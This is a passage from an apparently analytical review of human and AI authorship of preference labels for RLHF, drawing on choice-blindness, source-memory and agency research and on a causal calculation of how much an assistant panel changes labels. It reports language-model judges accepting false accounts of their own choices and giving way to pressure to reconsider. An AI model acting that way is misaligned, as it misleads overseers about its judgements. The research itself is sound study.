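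Another objection is that the students may have been rating how much their hand had contributed to a stop, rather than how far they had intended it. Reimer, in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, points out that two people moving one mouse are constantly pushing and responding to each other's pushes. On this reading, the students misjudged the effect of their hand and never had the impression that a thought had moved the cursor. Reimer's reading explains why forced and free stops received such similar ratings. It explains the timing effect less well, since hearing "swan" a second earlier or later shouldn't change how hard a hand has pushed. Perhaps it changed how hard the students thought they had pushed. If so, a well-timed word would still have led them to claim a larger share of a joint result, and a rater could make the same mistake about a panel.

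Other psychologists think the sense of agency depends less on inference than on movement. According to their account, the comparator model, the brain predicts how a movement will feel and look, and the movement feels like one's own if the prediction comes true. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, concludes that inference alone does not easily explain how the sense of agency varies when such predictions play a large part, and that a good theory would combine inference and prediction.

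For raters, though, the comparator provides little information about where a judgement came from. When a rater clicks on B and it lights up as expected, they correctly feel that they clicked on it, but this would happen however they had arrived at B. Nahmias similarly argues in a footnote that deciding involves no sensations from the limbs, so Wegner's cues are more likely to be sufficient for deciding than for moving an arm. Wegner's theory may therefore fit rating better than it fits its best-known experiments.

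Nahmias also distinguishes the feeling of causing a movement now from the broader experience of acting on plans made earlier. People who decide to get a beer from the fridge don't form a new intention for every step, but they still see the whole trip as their own doing. A rater might decide at the start of a shift to follow the panel unless an answer contains an obvious fault. Every resulting label would depend on the assistant, but the rater could reasonably claim to have chosen the policy. A developer would want to know about that policy but couldn't identify it from any single label.

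### Crediting someone else with one's own answers

People can also credit someone else with decisions that were entirely their own. In facilitated communication, a discredited technique for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that hamper speech, a helper steadied the person's hand at a keyboard. People who had never spoken seemed to type whole sentences. Then researchers gave the helper and the client different questions through headphones, and the typed answers matched the helper's questions. The helpers had been writing the messages themselves, but they appear to have sincerely believed that the messages came from their clients.

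*Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) examined the phenomenon in five experiments. The first tested whether people can keep what they know out of their answers. Sixty-four people heard 28 yes-or-no questions and had to answer as randomly as they could. Random answers would have been right about half the time, but participants got 82 per cent of the easy questions right ("Does a triangle have 3 sides?") and 54 per cent of the hard ones ("Did Alfred Hitchcock eat meat?"). They were partly aware of this, estimating that they had answered 70 per cent correctly overall; the true figure was 74 per cent.

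In the second experiment, some participants could win $50 for giving the most random answers. The prize did not make their answers more random, but it seems to have made them think it did. They estimated that 52 per cent of their answers were correct, when 64 per cent were. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes that instructions will get raters to ignore a panel. The participants were using knowledge of their own, but a recommendation also becomes something a rater knows once they have read it.

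The other three experiments imitated facilitated communication. Participants put two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no", and a partner's fingers rested on top. The experimenter told participants to sense which key the partner wanted to press, and not to answer the questions themselves. The partner worked for the researchers and never heard the questions, so any accuracy above chance came from the participant. Afterwards, participants judged how much of the influence over the answers was their own and how much was the partner's.

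| Experiment | Condition | Easy questions answered correctly | Influence credited to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (19 people) | Fingers touching | 87% | 36% |
| 4 (66 people) | After a film promoting the technique | 82%, both groups combined | 41% |
| 4 | After a film debunking it | 82%, both groups combined | 24% |
| 5 (70 people) | Fingers touching | 92% | 43% |
| 5 | Partner sitting nearby, no contact | 94% | 32% |

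The partner's true influence was zero throughout. None of the 19 people in the third experiment estimated it at zero, and six credited the partner with more than half. In the fourth, people who had watched the promotional film were also more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before they responded.

The 24 per cent figure after the debunking film is less striking than it looks, because zero was the end of the scale and any uncertainty or politeness would push the average above it. The experimenter had also told even these participants that the technique might work on people without disabilities. The gap between the two films is better evidence, because both groups used the same scale. Participants' beliefs about the partner changed how much credit they gave, but not their accuracy. In all three experiments, the number of easy questions a participant got right was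 almost unrelated to the share they credited to the partner. Wegner and colleagues conclude that producing an answer and deciding whose answer it was are separate processes.

A rater with a high opinion of AI could make this mistake by leaning towards B from the start and later crediting the panel for the choice. In the emissions study, people with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more of its errors. Belief in an assistant may therefore increase both its real influence and the influence people attribute to it, but not necessarily by the same amount.

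### Magicians' choices

Magicians can make people feel that they chose a card when they did not. *The apparent action causation* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) studied a trick called the Criss-Cross force. A spectator cuts a deck anywhere they like and sets the top part down beside the rest. The magician lays the bottom part crosswise over it, talks for a moment, then lifts that part off and invites the spectator to take "their" card, the top card of the pile underneath. That card was on top of the deck at the start, so it made no difference where the spectator cut.

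Half of the 60 people in the first experiment got this card. For the other half, the experimenter stacked the piles the other way round, so that they got the card they had cut to. Only two of the 30 people in the forced group realised what had happened, and the two groups reported about the same amount of control over the card. The data were 3.8 times more likely if there was no difference between the groups than if there was one, which counts as moderate evidence of no difference.

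However, neither group felt much in control. The average rating was 47 out of 100, and in a later experiment people typically explained low ratings by saying that the experimenter had told them which card to take or that they couldn't see its face. The trick left people unable to tell when their action mattered and when it didn't.

Pailhès and Kuhn then tried to expose the trick by numbering the backs of the cards. Five of 30 people saw through the usual version. In a simpler version, the experimenter skipped the crossing of the piles and pointed to the original top card as soon as people had cut the deck. Even then, only 14 of 30 realised that their cut had no effect. Many of the others said they had not looked at the numbers because they expected to get the card they cut to. People who worked it out reported less control than people who didn't, which suggests that the scale was measuring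 something real.

In the Criss-Cross force, people choose freely but the outcome is fixed, whereas an assistant influences the choice itself. Other tricks, such as the Visual Force, are more like an assistant. A magician flicks through a deck and asks someone to pick a card in their head, having arranged for one card to stay in view slightly longer than the rest. Pailhès and Kuhn report that 98 per cent of people in a study by Olson and colleagues picked that card, and that they felt they had chosen freely. Pre-highlighted labels on a form probably work in a similar way, although raters can usually see that the form was already marked, while the magician conceals the influence.

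### Measuring agency by timing

People asked how much control they felt may answer with whatever sounds reasonable, so many researchers use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key and hears a tone a fraction of a second later. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024) explain in *Sense of agency in joint action* that when the press is voluntary, people experience it as happening slightly later than it did and the tone as slightly earlier, so the interval between them seems shorter. If this shortening reflects a sense of agency, researchers can detect that sense without asking about it.

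In studies of people acting with a partner, Le Besnerais and colleagues consistently found binding for the partner's actions as well as the participant's own. It disappeared when a computer or robot replaced the human partner, even for the participant's own actions. A person working with a machine would then lose some of the feeling of acting at all, at a level below deliberate reflection.

But it is unclear whether binding measures agency. In one virtual reality experiment, people who sat still and watched a replica of their own arm press a button experienced the same shortening as people who pressed it themselves. Other studies found that binding grows as it becomes more likely that one event caused the other. Binding may therefore show that people expect the tone to follow the press, whether or not they feel responsible for either.

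*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared working alone, with another person and with a computer. Forty-six students sat in pairs, on either side of a screen, and each held a motorised arm that moved a cursor. They used the cursor to press a virtual button, which sounded a tone 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, and then estimated the delay. In the joint conditions, the cursor sat midway between the two partners' positions, and each student felt a pull towards it. The computer partner picked one of two buttons at random and dragged the student's hand to it.

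On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated their agency at 2.6 when working alone, 0.2 with a human partner and −2.2 with the computer. Their estimates of the delay, averaged over all trials, did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so binding did not reflect the sharp drop in felt agency that nearly every participant reported.

Binding did vary within the human pairs. It was stronger in students who felt they had acted intentionally than in those who felt they had not, and stronger in the partner whose movements tended to lead. Woolford and Suzuki found no such relationship with the computer, but they couldn't run the same comparison because all but two students denied having agency with the computer. They conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict what their movements will do.

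Intentional binding is therefore of little use for studying rating. A click on B isn't followed by a tone, as an action is in binding experiments, and the part of the judgement whose authorship is in doubt is over before the rater clicks. Raters' reports of how much control they felt are imperfect, but they are at least about the decision.

People don't always report feeling less in control when a machine helps them. Pagliari and colleagues describe a flight simulator study in which people felt less responsible for avoiding a collision as the autopilot took over more of the manoeuvre. But they also describe a game in which players steered a dot using delayed controls. When a computer discarded only their wrong commands, players felt more in control than those whose commands all took effect. They seem to have judged their control by how well the dot moved. Something similar may have happened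 in New York, where raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task.

### Writing with an AI

Writing is closer to rating than steering a dot is, because the assistant contributes words and ideas. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of 109 papers on AI writing tools, reports that Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and Poddar and colleagues both found that biased models changed both the text people wrote with them and the writers' own opinions.

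If an assistant changes a rater's opinion, the rater could still give an entirely sincere preference label, because it would accurately report what they now think. This wouldn't necessarily be misattributed authorship, since the rater may know that the assistant changed their mind. People change their minds after reading a newspaper editorial and know that it persuaded them. To find out whether people misjudge what changed their opinion, a researcher has to ask them what they think changed it, as well as measure how much it changed.

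In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, by Draxler and colleagues, people knew that the text was not their own even though they didn't credit the AI. One would expect them to know this when the other possible cause of the text, the AI, is so obvious. Reza and colleagues add that people in the same research reported less control as the AI gave them more support. They also cite work by Lee and colleagues in which writers' sense of ownership rose with the share of the text they had written themselves.

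In the ghostwriter experiments, people felt more ownership of the text when they had more influence over it, but not when it was personalised. A larger, more recent experiment found the reverse. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to name a goal, such as walking more or cutting their screen time. Of these, 240 got a small app that a language model had written for their goal, and the other 60 got a standard app. Among the 240, the researchers independently varied whether the model received a list of the person's interests and whether the person could ask for changes afterwards.

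People whose app drew on their interests felt more ownership of it than people whose app used only their goal and the features they had picked. They were also more likely to see the app as something they had built themselves, although the model had built it in both cases. Being able to revise the app had no detectable effect. Among people who could revise, those who made more changes felt less ownership, perhaps only because people who disliked their app kept trying to fix it.

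The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, and an app for walking more is very different from a piece of writing. But the newer results fit Wegner's consistency cue. People seem to have judged an app to be their own work partly because it matched what they already had in mind. If that holds for rating, an assistant's recommendations would be especially easy to mistake for the rater's own judgement when the assistant had learned the rater's habits and phrased its recommendations to match. However, *Vibe Interventions* measured ownership of a product, and people can feel that something is theirs without believing they made any decisions about it.

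### From writing to rating

An assisted judgement can feel like a rater's own because the rater sees only a click, which they made themselves, whereas a writer can look at a page and see roughly how much of it they typed.

Research on control suggests that the feeling of having chosen will depend on the form of the assistance. According to Pagliari and colleagues, people feel more agency when an action is easy to select, and less when they have fewer options or are following orders. A recommendation makes B easier to select, so it could strengthen the feeling of having chosen it, while a form with B already ticked is closer to an order and might weaken that feeling. These findings come from simple actions such as pressing keys, and may not hold for a choice that takes a minute of reading.

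Wegner's theory implies a problem for developers who prefer the less leading kinds of help. Quotations and critiques may well influence raters less than verdicts do, but raters could find that influence harder to notice. A verdict of "B is better" is an obvious alternative cause of the rater's choice, so a rater who agrees with it has a reason to wonder who decided. A critique stating that answer A never tells the user what to do leaves the rater to draw the conclusion. If the rater then thinks "so B is better", that thought comes just before the click, matches it, and seems to be the rater's own. The highlighted errors that lowered the translators' scores may have worked this way.

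None of these experiments tested that. A test would have raters compare chatbot answers with and without different kinds of panel, and say how much of each choice was their own. Researchers could then check whether the groups that claimed the most independence were the ones whose choices shifted least. Adding a question to the form, such as "Did the assistant influence your choice?", would not replace this comparison. The answer would only describe how much the choice felt like the rater's own, and people in the card experiment reported much the same control whether or not their cut had determined the card.

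## What raters remember and defend afterwards

A developer or auditor who doubts a label can ask the rater, perhaps a week later, whether B was the rater's own verdict or the panel's. A project can also require raters to write down their reasons as they work, on the theory that people who can explain a choice must have made it. The first check depends on how well raters remember where a judgement came from, and the second on how well they know what led them to it.

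### How people work out where an idea came from

Source memory is memory of where an idea or text came from, rather than what it said. A rater may clearly remember that B suggested a trial period of unpaid leave, but not who first pointed out that this was B's strength.

According to the leading account, the source monitoring framework, people have to infer where a memory came from because memories are not labelled with their source. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, explain that people base this inference on what the memory contains and what they expect memories of each kind to be like. Memories of things seen or heard usually include more sights, sounds, times and places, while memories of a person's own thoughts include more traces of the mental effort that produced them. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of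 a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio. When such details are faint, people go by how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind, and they can mistake that ease for a sign that they thought of it themselves.

People usually make these inferences quickly and without deliberation, and the inferences can go wrong in either direction. Johnson and Mitchell describe people who heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher and later remembered hearing that he broke it. The listeners had drawn that conclusion themselves and credited it to the speaker. A rater who read a critique of answer A and concluded that B was better could remember the panel recommending B, when it had only criticised A.

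People make more mistakes about where an idea came from when they were only half paying attention, when the possible sources are similar, and when they have little time to decide. They take more care when a mistake would be serious. A long shift of comparing chatbot answers probably meets most of the conditions for error, and an assistant's short remarks about two answers can be much like a rater's own thoughts.

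### Forty ideas, a week later

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested source memory, here meaning whether people remember what came from them and what came from a chatbot. The study gave 184 people in the United States and Britain eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants produced five ideas of one to three keywords for each problem, then a sentence about each of their 40 ideas. For half of the ideas, they had to paste in the words of a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, and for the other half the researchers locked the chatbot. The sentences were split the same way, so everyone produced all four combinations of their own and the chatbot's ideas and sentences.

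About a week later, participants saw the problems and sentences again without the keywords, mixed with 20 sentences they had never worked on. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support, and how confident they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

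| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Claimed the idea as their own | Mean confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 92.4% | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| AI | Self | 37.7% | 62.3% | 80.0 |
| Self | AI | 64.0% | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 20.7% | 78.9 |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words gave the right answer less than half the time, which is worse than chance. Their confidence was still 80 out of 100, and it was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong. For ideas they had both thought of and written up themselves, their confidence was about ten points higher when they were right.

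Even in the worst result, people could still partly tell their own ideas from the AI's. Among ideas they had written up themselves, they claimed 92 per cent of their own and 62 per cent of the AI's. Among ideas the AI had written up, they claimed 64 per cent of their own and 21 per cent of the AI's. Whether an idea was their own or the AI's, they were much more likely to claim it if they had written the sentence. They seem to have recognised their own sentence and inferred that the idea was theirs too. More than half mentioned using the writing style as a clue, which fits this explanation.

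Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised an item truly remembered its source 39 per cent of the time for ideas and 62 per cent for sentences. When memory failed, people guessed "with AI support" for 43 per cent of ideas and 60 per cent of sentences, so they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with wording. The researchers suggest that an abstract idea feels like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence seems like something a chatbot would write.

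Some of the answers counted as errors may be partly right. A participant could have told the chatbot their idea and pasted back its version, and the study would still have counted the idea as made with AI. In that case, "on my own" would fairly describe how they came up with the idea, though not the keywords.

### Putting a verdict into one's own words

Suppose the form asks for a justification. The panel has recommended B for its concrete next step, and the rater writes, "He can try B's plan before he quits for good." The rater has put the assistant's verdict into their own words, as in the worst condition of the chatbot experiment. If an auditor showed the rater that sentence a week later and asked whose verdict it was, the rater might well confidently claim it.

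This is only an analogy, because the participants were inventing solutions rather than comparing two texts. A rater questioned at the end of the task would also presumably remember more than one questioned a week later. The participants alternated between working with the chatbot and without it, so they could confuse the two, whereas a rater whose screen always shows the panel would know that it had been there. That rater would have difficulty telling whether they had followed the panel or merely agreed with it, which nobody asked in this study.

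Older research, done without AI, suggests that working on an idea makes people claim it as their own. In Perfect and Stark (2012), *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, students in groups of four took turns thinking of new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. They then wrote three improvements to each idea in one set, pictured the ideas in a second set, and did nothing further with a third. A week later, they tried to recall only their own ideas. Each set contained about a dozen ideas from other people. Of these, students wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas from the untouched set, 0.50 from the pictured set and about 1.4 from the improved set.

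The students claimed ideas they had improved for an older person's use just as often as ideas they had improved for their own, so tailoring ideas to themselves does not explain the error. Perfect and Stark think that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as inventing one, and that people later remember doing the work and take it as a sign that the idea was theirs. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, found the same pattern when they offered people money to avoid claiming others' ideas. In another experiment from this group, people claimed their partner's ideas about as often whether the researchers had presented the partner as an expert or a novice. A rater's respect for the assistant may therefore do little to prevent the rater from claiming its ideas.

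The students claimed only about 11 per cent of the improved ideas, compared with 62 per cent in the worst chatbot condition. But the students had to recall ideas unprompted and could leave blanks, while the chatbot users had to answer "on my own" or "with AI support" for every sentence they recognised. The older experiments are better evidence for what causes the error than for how often raters would make it.

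A developer might require justifications so that raters think harder before following the assistant. But if the same cause operates in rating, raters who still follow the assistant may be more likely to remember its verdict as their own than if they had just clicked, because they will have done some work on it.

Disclosure rules also rely on memory. People in the ghostwriter experiments chose not to credit the AI, but an honest reviewer who misremembers doesn't know there is anything to disclose. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that disclosure can't rest on recollection alone and recommend that systems log what the AI contributed.

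### Defending a choice one did not make

People can lose track of a choice within seconds. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then presented the chosen photograph again and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used sleight of hand to present the rejected photograph instead. Participants objected on only 13 per cent of those trials. On most of the others, they explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

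Choice blindness is the failure to notice that a choice presented as your own is not the one you made. The BPS Research Digest reported that people's explanations for swapped choices were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those for their real choices. Later experiments found the same effect with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, and moral and political opinions. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who typed their explanations. The participants objected to 16.9 per cent of the swaps.

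The Swedish group behind the original experiment describes the swap, in its *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), as a way to "get between" a person's decision and its outcome, and so to test what people know about their own reasons. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the work as a continuation of research by Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgements. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

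The reasons people give for their real choices read just like the reasons they give for swapped ones. Johansson and colleagues have suggested that people may therefore be making up their reasons in both cases. The similarity doesn't show this, because a remembered reason and an invented one could still read alike. But the similarity is a problem under either explanation for anyone who has only a rater's written justification to go on.

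How often people notice a swap varies widely. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of the swaps, while adults answering moral questions caught between a third and a half. People seem to notice more when they know the options well or care about them. A paid rater comparing two unfamiliar chatbot answers is more like someone looking at strangers' faces than like a child choosing chocolate.

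### Swapped answers in a rating task

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu adapted the face experiment to preference labels. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. They saw each prompt with both responses side by side and picked the better one. On half of the trials, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed only one response, with no A or B label, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." On four trials per person, 200 in all, that response was the one they had rejected.

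Participants objected on 9 per cent of these trials, leaving 91 per cent of the swaps undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people never objected. When they did not object, their justifications were no different from genuine ones in length or in how long they took to write. Wu had language models sort all 200 justifications by which response the content matched, and then checked the results by hand:

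| Kind of justification | Share of swapped trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Accepted: the reasons fit the response on the page | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped-in response had one |
| Recall: the reasons fit the response the person had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that appeared only in the original choice |
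| Generic: the reasons fit either | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose a response that explained Lucifer's name "the morning star" as a reference to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised that response as "specific and accurate" and repeated its claim about the object's brightness.

These categories make the headline figure less dramatic. Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly defended the wrong response. In another 69, people described the response they had actually picked, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page, or because they noticed the swap and ignored it. Other researchers have counted a clear reference to the original choice as a sign that the person noticed. If all 69 qualified under that rule, the detection rate would rise from 9 to 43.5 per cent.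 Many of the choices were probably also close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, and defending either of two responses that seem about equally good is not very strange.

The experiment does not estimate how often an assistant changes a label. It involved no assistant, and the swap came after the rater's choice, so nobody tried to influence that choice. The recorded label need not have changed, so the result does not mean that 91 per cent of labels were wrong. Wu also acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot.

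It does bear on review. Suppose a developer sends labels back with the message "You chose B. Please confirm and say why." If B came from a software error, or the rater just clicked on whatever the panel suggested, many raters will probably confirm it and give a reason.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models acting as judges. After a model had picked a response and explained its choice, a message thanked it for picking the other one and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4 and 33 per cent. However, the models could reread their own explanations in the conversation. When the first answer was only a letter, four models accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Pressure was more effective than misinformation. When the message described the choice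 correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model gave way 91.4 per cent of the time. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. For at least some of these judges, the resistance that one might have credited to self-knowledge came from a written record of their original reasons, which the human participants did not have.

### Noticing and staying silent

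Someone who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original face experiment had ruled out the possibility that people were simply afraid to say something odd was going on. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer and explained their choices aloud, with eight swaps per person. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick, showed them all the pairs and asked them to pick out the swapped ones.

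The participants had objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass, and rarely picked unswapped pairs. Eye tracking also showed that their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, widened more on average after a swap than after a correct photograph, even on trials where the person said nothing. One participant reacted to the first swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for the choice anyway.

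Ten people never objected during their explanations, and nine of them said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others assumed they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. Raters could easily make the same assumptions about a labelling platform. They might also worry that complaining would slow them down or make them look careless.

The evidence was weaker in a second experiment, which used black-and-white faces. Its 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported at the time. The memory test may have been too hard, since they also missed almost half of the swaps they had objected to aloud. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about 65 per cent of all the unreported swaps across the two experiments, but most of those cases come from the photographs. After learning about the trick, some participants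 may also have worked out the answers by looking for pairs where they preferred the other picture.

Silent noticing probably happened in Wu's experiment too. In the final questionnaire, nine people described the swaps although they had not objected to any. Wu argues that this makes no difference in practice, because a platform that collects only labels can't distinguish people who missed a swap from people who kept quiet. That is true of the data, but the two groups need different remedies. A button marked "This isn't what I chose" might be enough for raters who notice a swap and say nothing, but it would do little for those who don't notice. The two groups also differ in felt authorship, because a rater who stays silent about a wrong label knows that it isn't theirs, even if the dataset attributes it to them.

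### How a defended choice affects the next one

Accepting a swapped choice can change what people prefer later. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same faces a second time. After a swap, people were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected, and they gave it higher ratings. Other experiments secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, and this shifted how they intended to vote.

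Taya and colleagues point out a possible flaw in the early face studies. Participants rated the two faces straight after explaining their choice, and the supposedly chosen face always came first, so anyone who habitually scored the first face higher would have seemed to change their mind. In the Singapore experiment, participants instead rated all the faces in random order, about six minutes after choosing on average. The gap between the chosen and the rejected face, in standard deviations, depended on what had happened in between:

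| After the choice | Gap the same day | Gap about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped-in face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The swap weakened people's preferences without usually reversing them. They rated the rejected face higher in 24 per cent of swapped pairs and 15 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. After two weeks the effect had disappeared.

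The middle row is the most relevant to rating because it involved no deception. Explaining a real choice widened the gap from 0.68 to 0.91. Taya and colleagues can't say whether participants concentrated on the good points of the face in front of them or whether their belief about what they had chosen changed how much they liked it. In either case, people moved towards the option they thought they had picked.

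A rater who has just written three sentences praising B's concrete next step might therefore give more weight to next steps in the following pair, even if the panel is switched off for that pair. An effect that fades within two weeks could still last a whole shift. It could also undermine a reliability check in which raters judge the same pair again later that day, because matching labels might reflect either a stable preference or one created by writing the first justification. No one seems to have tested this with chatbot answers, and preferences between faces may be easier to change than opinions about advice.

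### What a written reason can certify

A justification can help show that a label is right, whoever made the judgement. A reviewer can check "B gives the user a next step and A doesn't" by reading the two answers. Generic praise gives the reviewer nothing to check, and more than a third of the justifications in Wu's swapped trials were of that kind. A reviewer still has to check a specific reason before counting it as a good one, as the example of the rater who called the planet answer accurate shows.

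Justifications are much weaker evidence of authorship, and they are most useful when they don't fit the response on the page. A reviewer who compared Wu's justifications with the responses on the page could have flagged the 69 that described the other response, even though their writers had raised no objection, but would have missed the 42 that fitted the wrong response.

Comparing reasons with answers works even less well for assisted labels. In Wu's experiment, people chose before they received the false information, so what they wrote could still reflect their original choice. A rater with an assistant reads the recommendation before choosing. The recommendation, the choice and the written reason will then normally agree, so a reviewer will find no mismatch even if the rater would have chosen differently without the recommendation. A reason written before the recommendation appeared would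 be better evidence, since it couldn't have come from the assistant.

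## Whose preference an assisted label records

We can define causal authorship by comparing what the same rater would do in three situations: the panel recommends A, the panel recommends B, or there is no panel. This definition doesn't rely on the rater's memory or a written reason, neither of which can settle who chose B.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, apply this idea to people who make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hire someone, with advice from an algorithm. They sort the possible responses into four types, based on what a person chooses when the algorithm recommends yes, recommends no, or gives no advice. Some people ignore the advice and choose the same option every time, some comply with it, and some defy it by choosing the opposite. Others make one choice without advice and switch to the other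 when they get any, whichever option it favours. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that nobody defies or switches, because both make little sense unless the algorithm is bad or someone has a reason to resist it. Under this assumption, called monotonicity, a recommendation can only move people towards the option it favours.

Many raters who pick B after the panel recommends A presumably prefer B and would pick it regardless, so picking B is not necessarily defiance. The types also describe a response to one item, not a kind of person. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online hiring game with 1,083 people, who knew that every engineering applicant was good but were unsure about the others. Participants with an algorithm departed from its advice 20 to 28 per cent of the time, depending on the version, often to hire an engineer.

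### The calculation for A and B

Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose A when they work alone, and a recommendation triples the odds that a rater chooses the recommended answer. These numbers are invented, but if the raters in the New York study decided independently, roughly tripling the odds would produce majorities like those in that study.

Raters working alone choose A at odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. A recommendation for A raises the odds to 4.5, and a recommendation for B lowers them to 0.5. Converted back into percentages:

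$$\frac{4.5}{1+4.5}\approx 82\% \qquad \frac{0.5}{1+0.5}\approx 33\%$$

82 per cent of raters choose A when the panel recommends it, and 33 per cent still choose A when the panel recommends B.

If nobody defies the panel or switches, these figures determine the share of each type. The 33 per cent who choose A when the panel recommends B would always choose A, and the 18 per cent who choose B when it recommends A would always choose B. The remaining 49 per cent follow the panel either way. Without the panel, 60 per cent choose A. Subtracting the 33 per cent who always choose A leaves 27 per cent who are followers leaning towards A. The other 22 per cent are followers leaning towards B.

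| Response to this pair | A recommended | No panel | B recommended | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | A | 33% |
| Follows, leans towards A | A | A | B | 27% |
| Follows, leans towards B | A | B | B | 22% |
| Always B | B | B | B | 18% |

When the panel recommends A, 82 raters in 100 choose A, but 22 of them would have chosen B without the panel, which is about 27 per cent of the A labels. When the panel recommends B, as it did for the question about the ageing father, 67 raters in 100 choose B, but 27 of them would have chosen A without it, which is 40 per cent of the B labels. The panel changes a larger share of the labels when it recommends the less popular answer, because fewer raters would have chosen that answer anyway.

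The size of the panel's influence also depends on the comparison. Only 27 per cent of the A labels would have been B with no panel, but 59 per cent would have been B if the panel had recommended B instead. A developer needs the smaller number to decide whether to use an assistant, and the larger one to judge how much somebody could steer the labels by tampering with the assistant.

"No panel" has to mean that the rater works without one altogether. If the panel is usually there but stays blank for this pair, the rater may infer that the answers are close, or may read them more carefully. McLaughlin and Spiess distinguish the two situations for that reason. They also point out that people's response to one recommendation depends on how the algorithm behaves in general. If the panel recommended B for every pair, raters would presumably soon ignore it.

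### Why nobody can sort the labels one by one

A developer can estimate the shares by assigning raters to the three situations at random. Each group should then contain roughly the same mix of types, so the developer can work out the table from the percentage choosing A in each group. Researchers who run field experiments use the same arithmetic. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from EGAP, a network of political scientists, gives an example in which 10 per cent of the people offered a treatment refuse it and 10 per cent of those not offered it get it anyway. The other 80 per cent must be people who take the treatment only if offered it.

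Nothing similar works for a single label. If a rater chose A after the panel recommended A, that rater could belong to any of the first three rows, and nobody can see what they would have done without the panel. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the general form of this problem. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both did happen. With random assignment and monotonicity, this comes to

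$$\frac{P(\text{A}\mid\text{A recommended})-P(\text{A}\mid\text{no panel})}{P(\text{A}\mid\text{A recommended})}=\frac{0.82-0.60}{0.82}\approx 0.27$$

The 27 per cent is a proportion of the A labels, not the assistant's share of each label. Some labels depended entirely on the panel, and others didn't depend on it at all.

The 27 per cent estimate depends on both assumptions. If the developer shows the panel only for difficult pairs, comparing labels with and without it will mix the panel's effect with the effect of difficulty. If some raters defy the panel or switch, 27 per cent becomes a minimum. The maximum is 49 per cent, because only 40 raters in 100 choose B without the panel, and if all of them moved to A, they would account for 40 of the 82 A labels. Monotonicity allows one exception to the rule about single labels, because a B given after a recommendation for A must then come from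 someone who would always choose B. But the label can't show whether that rater was defying the panel, so the exception holds only if monotonicity does.

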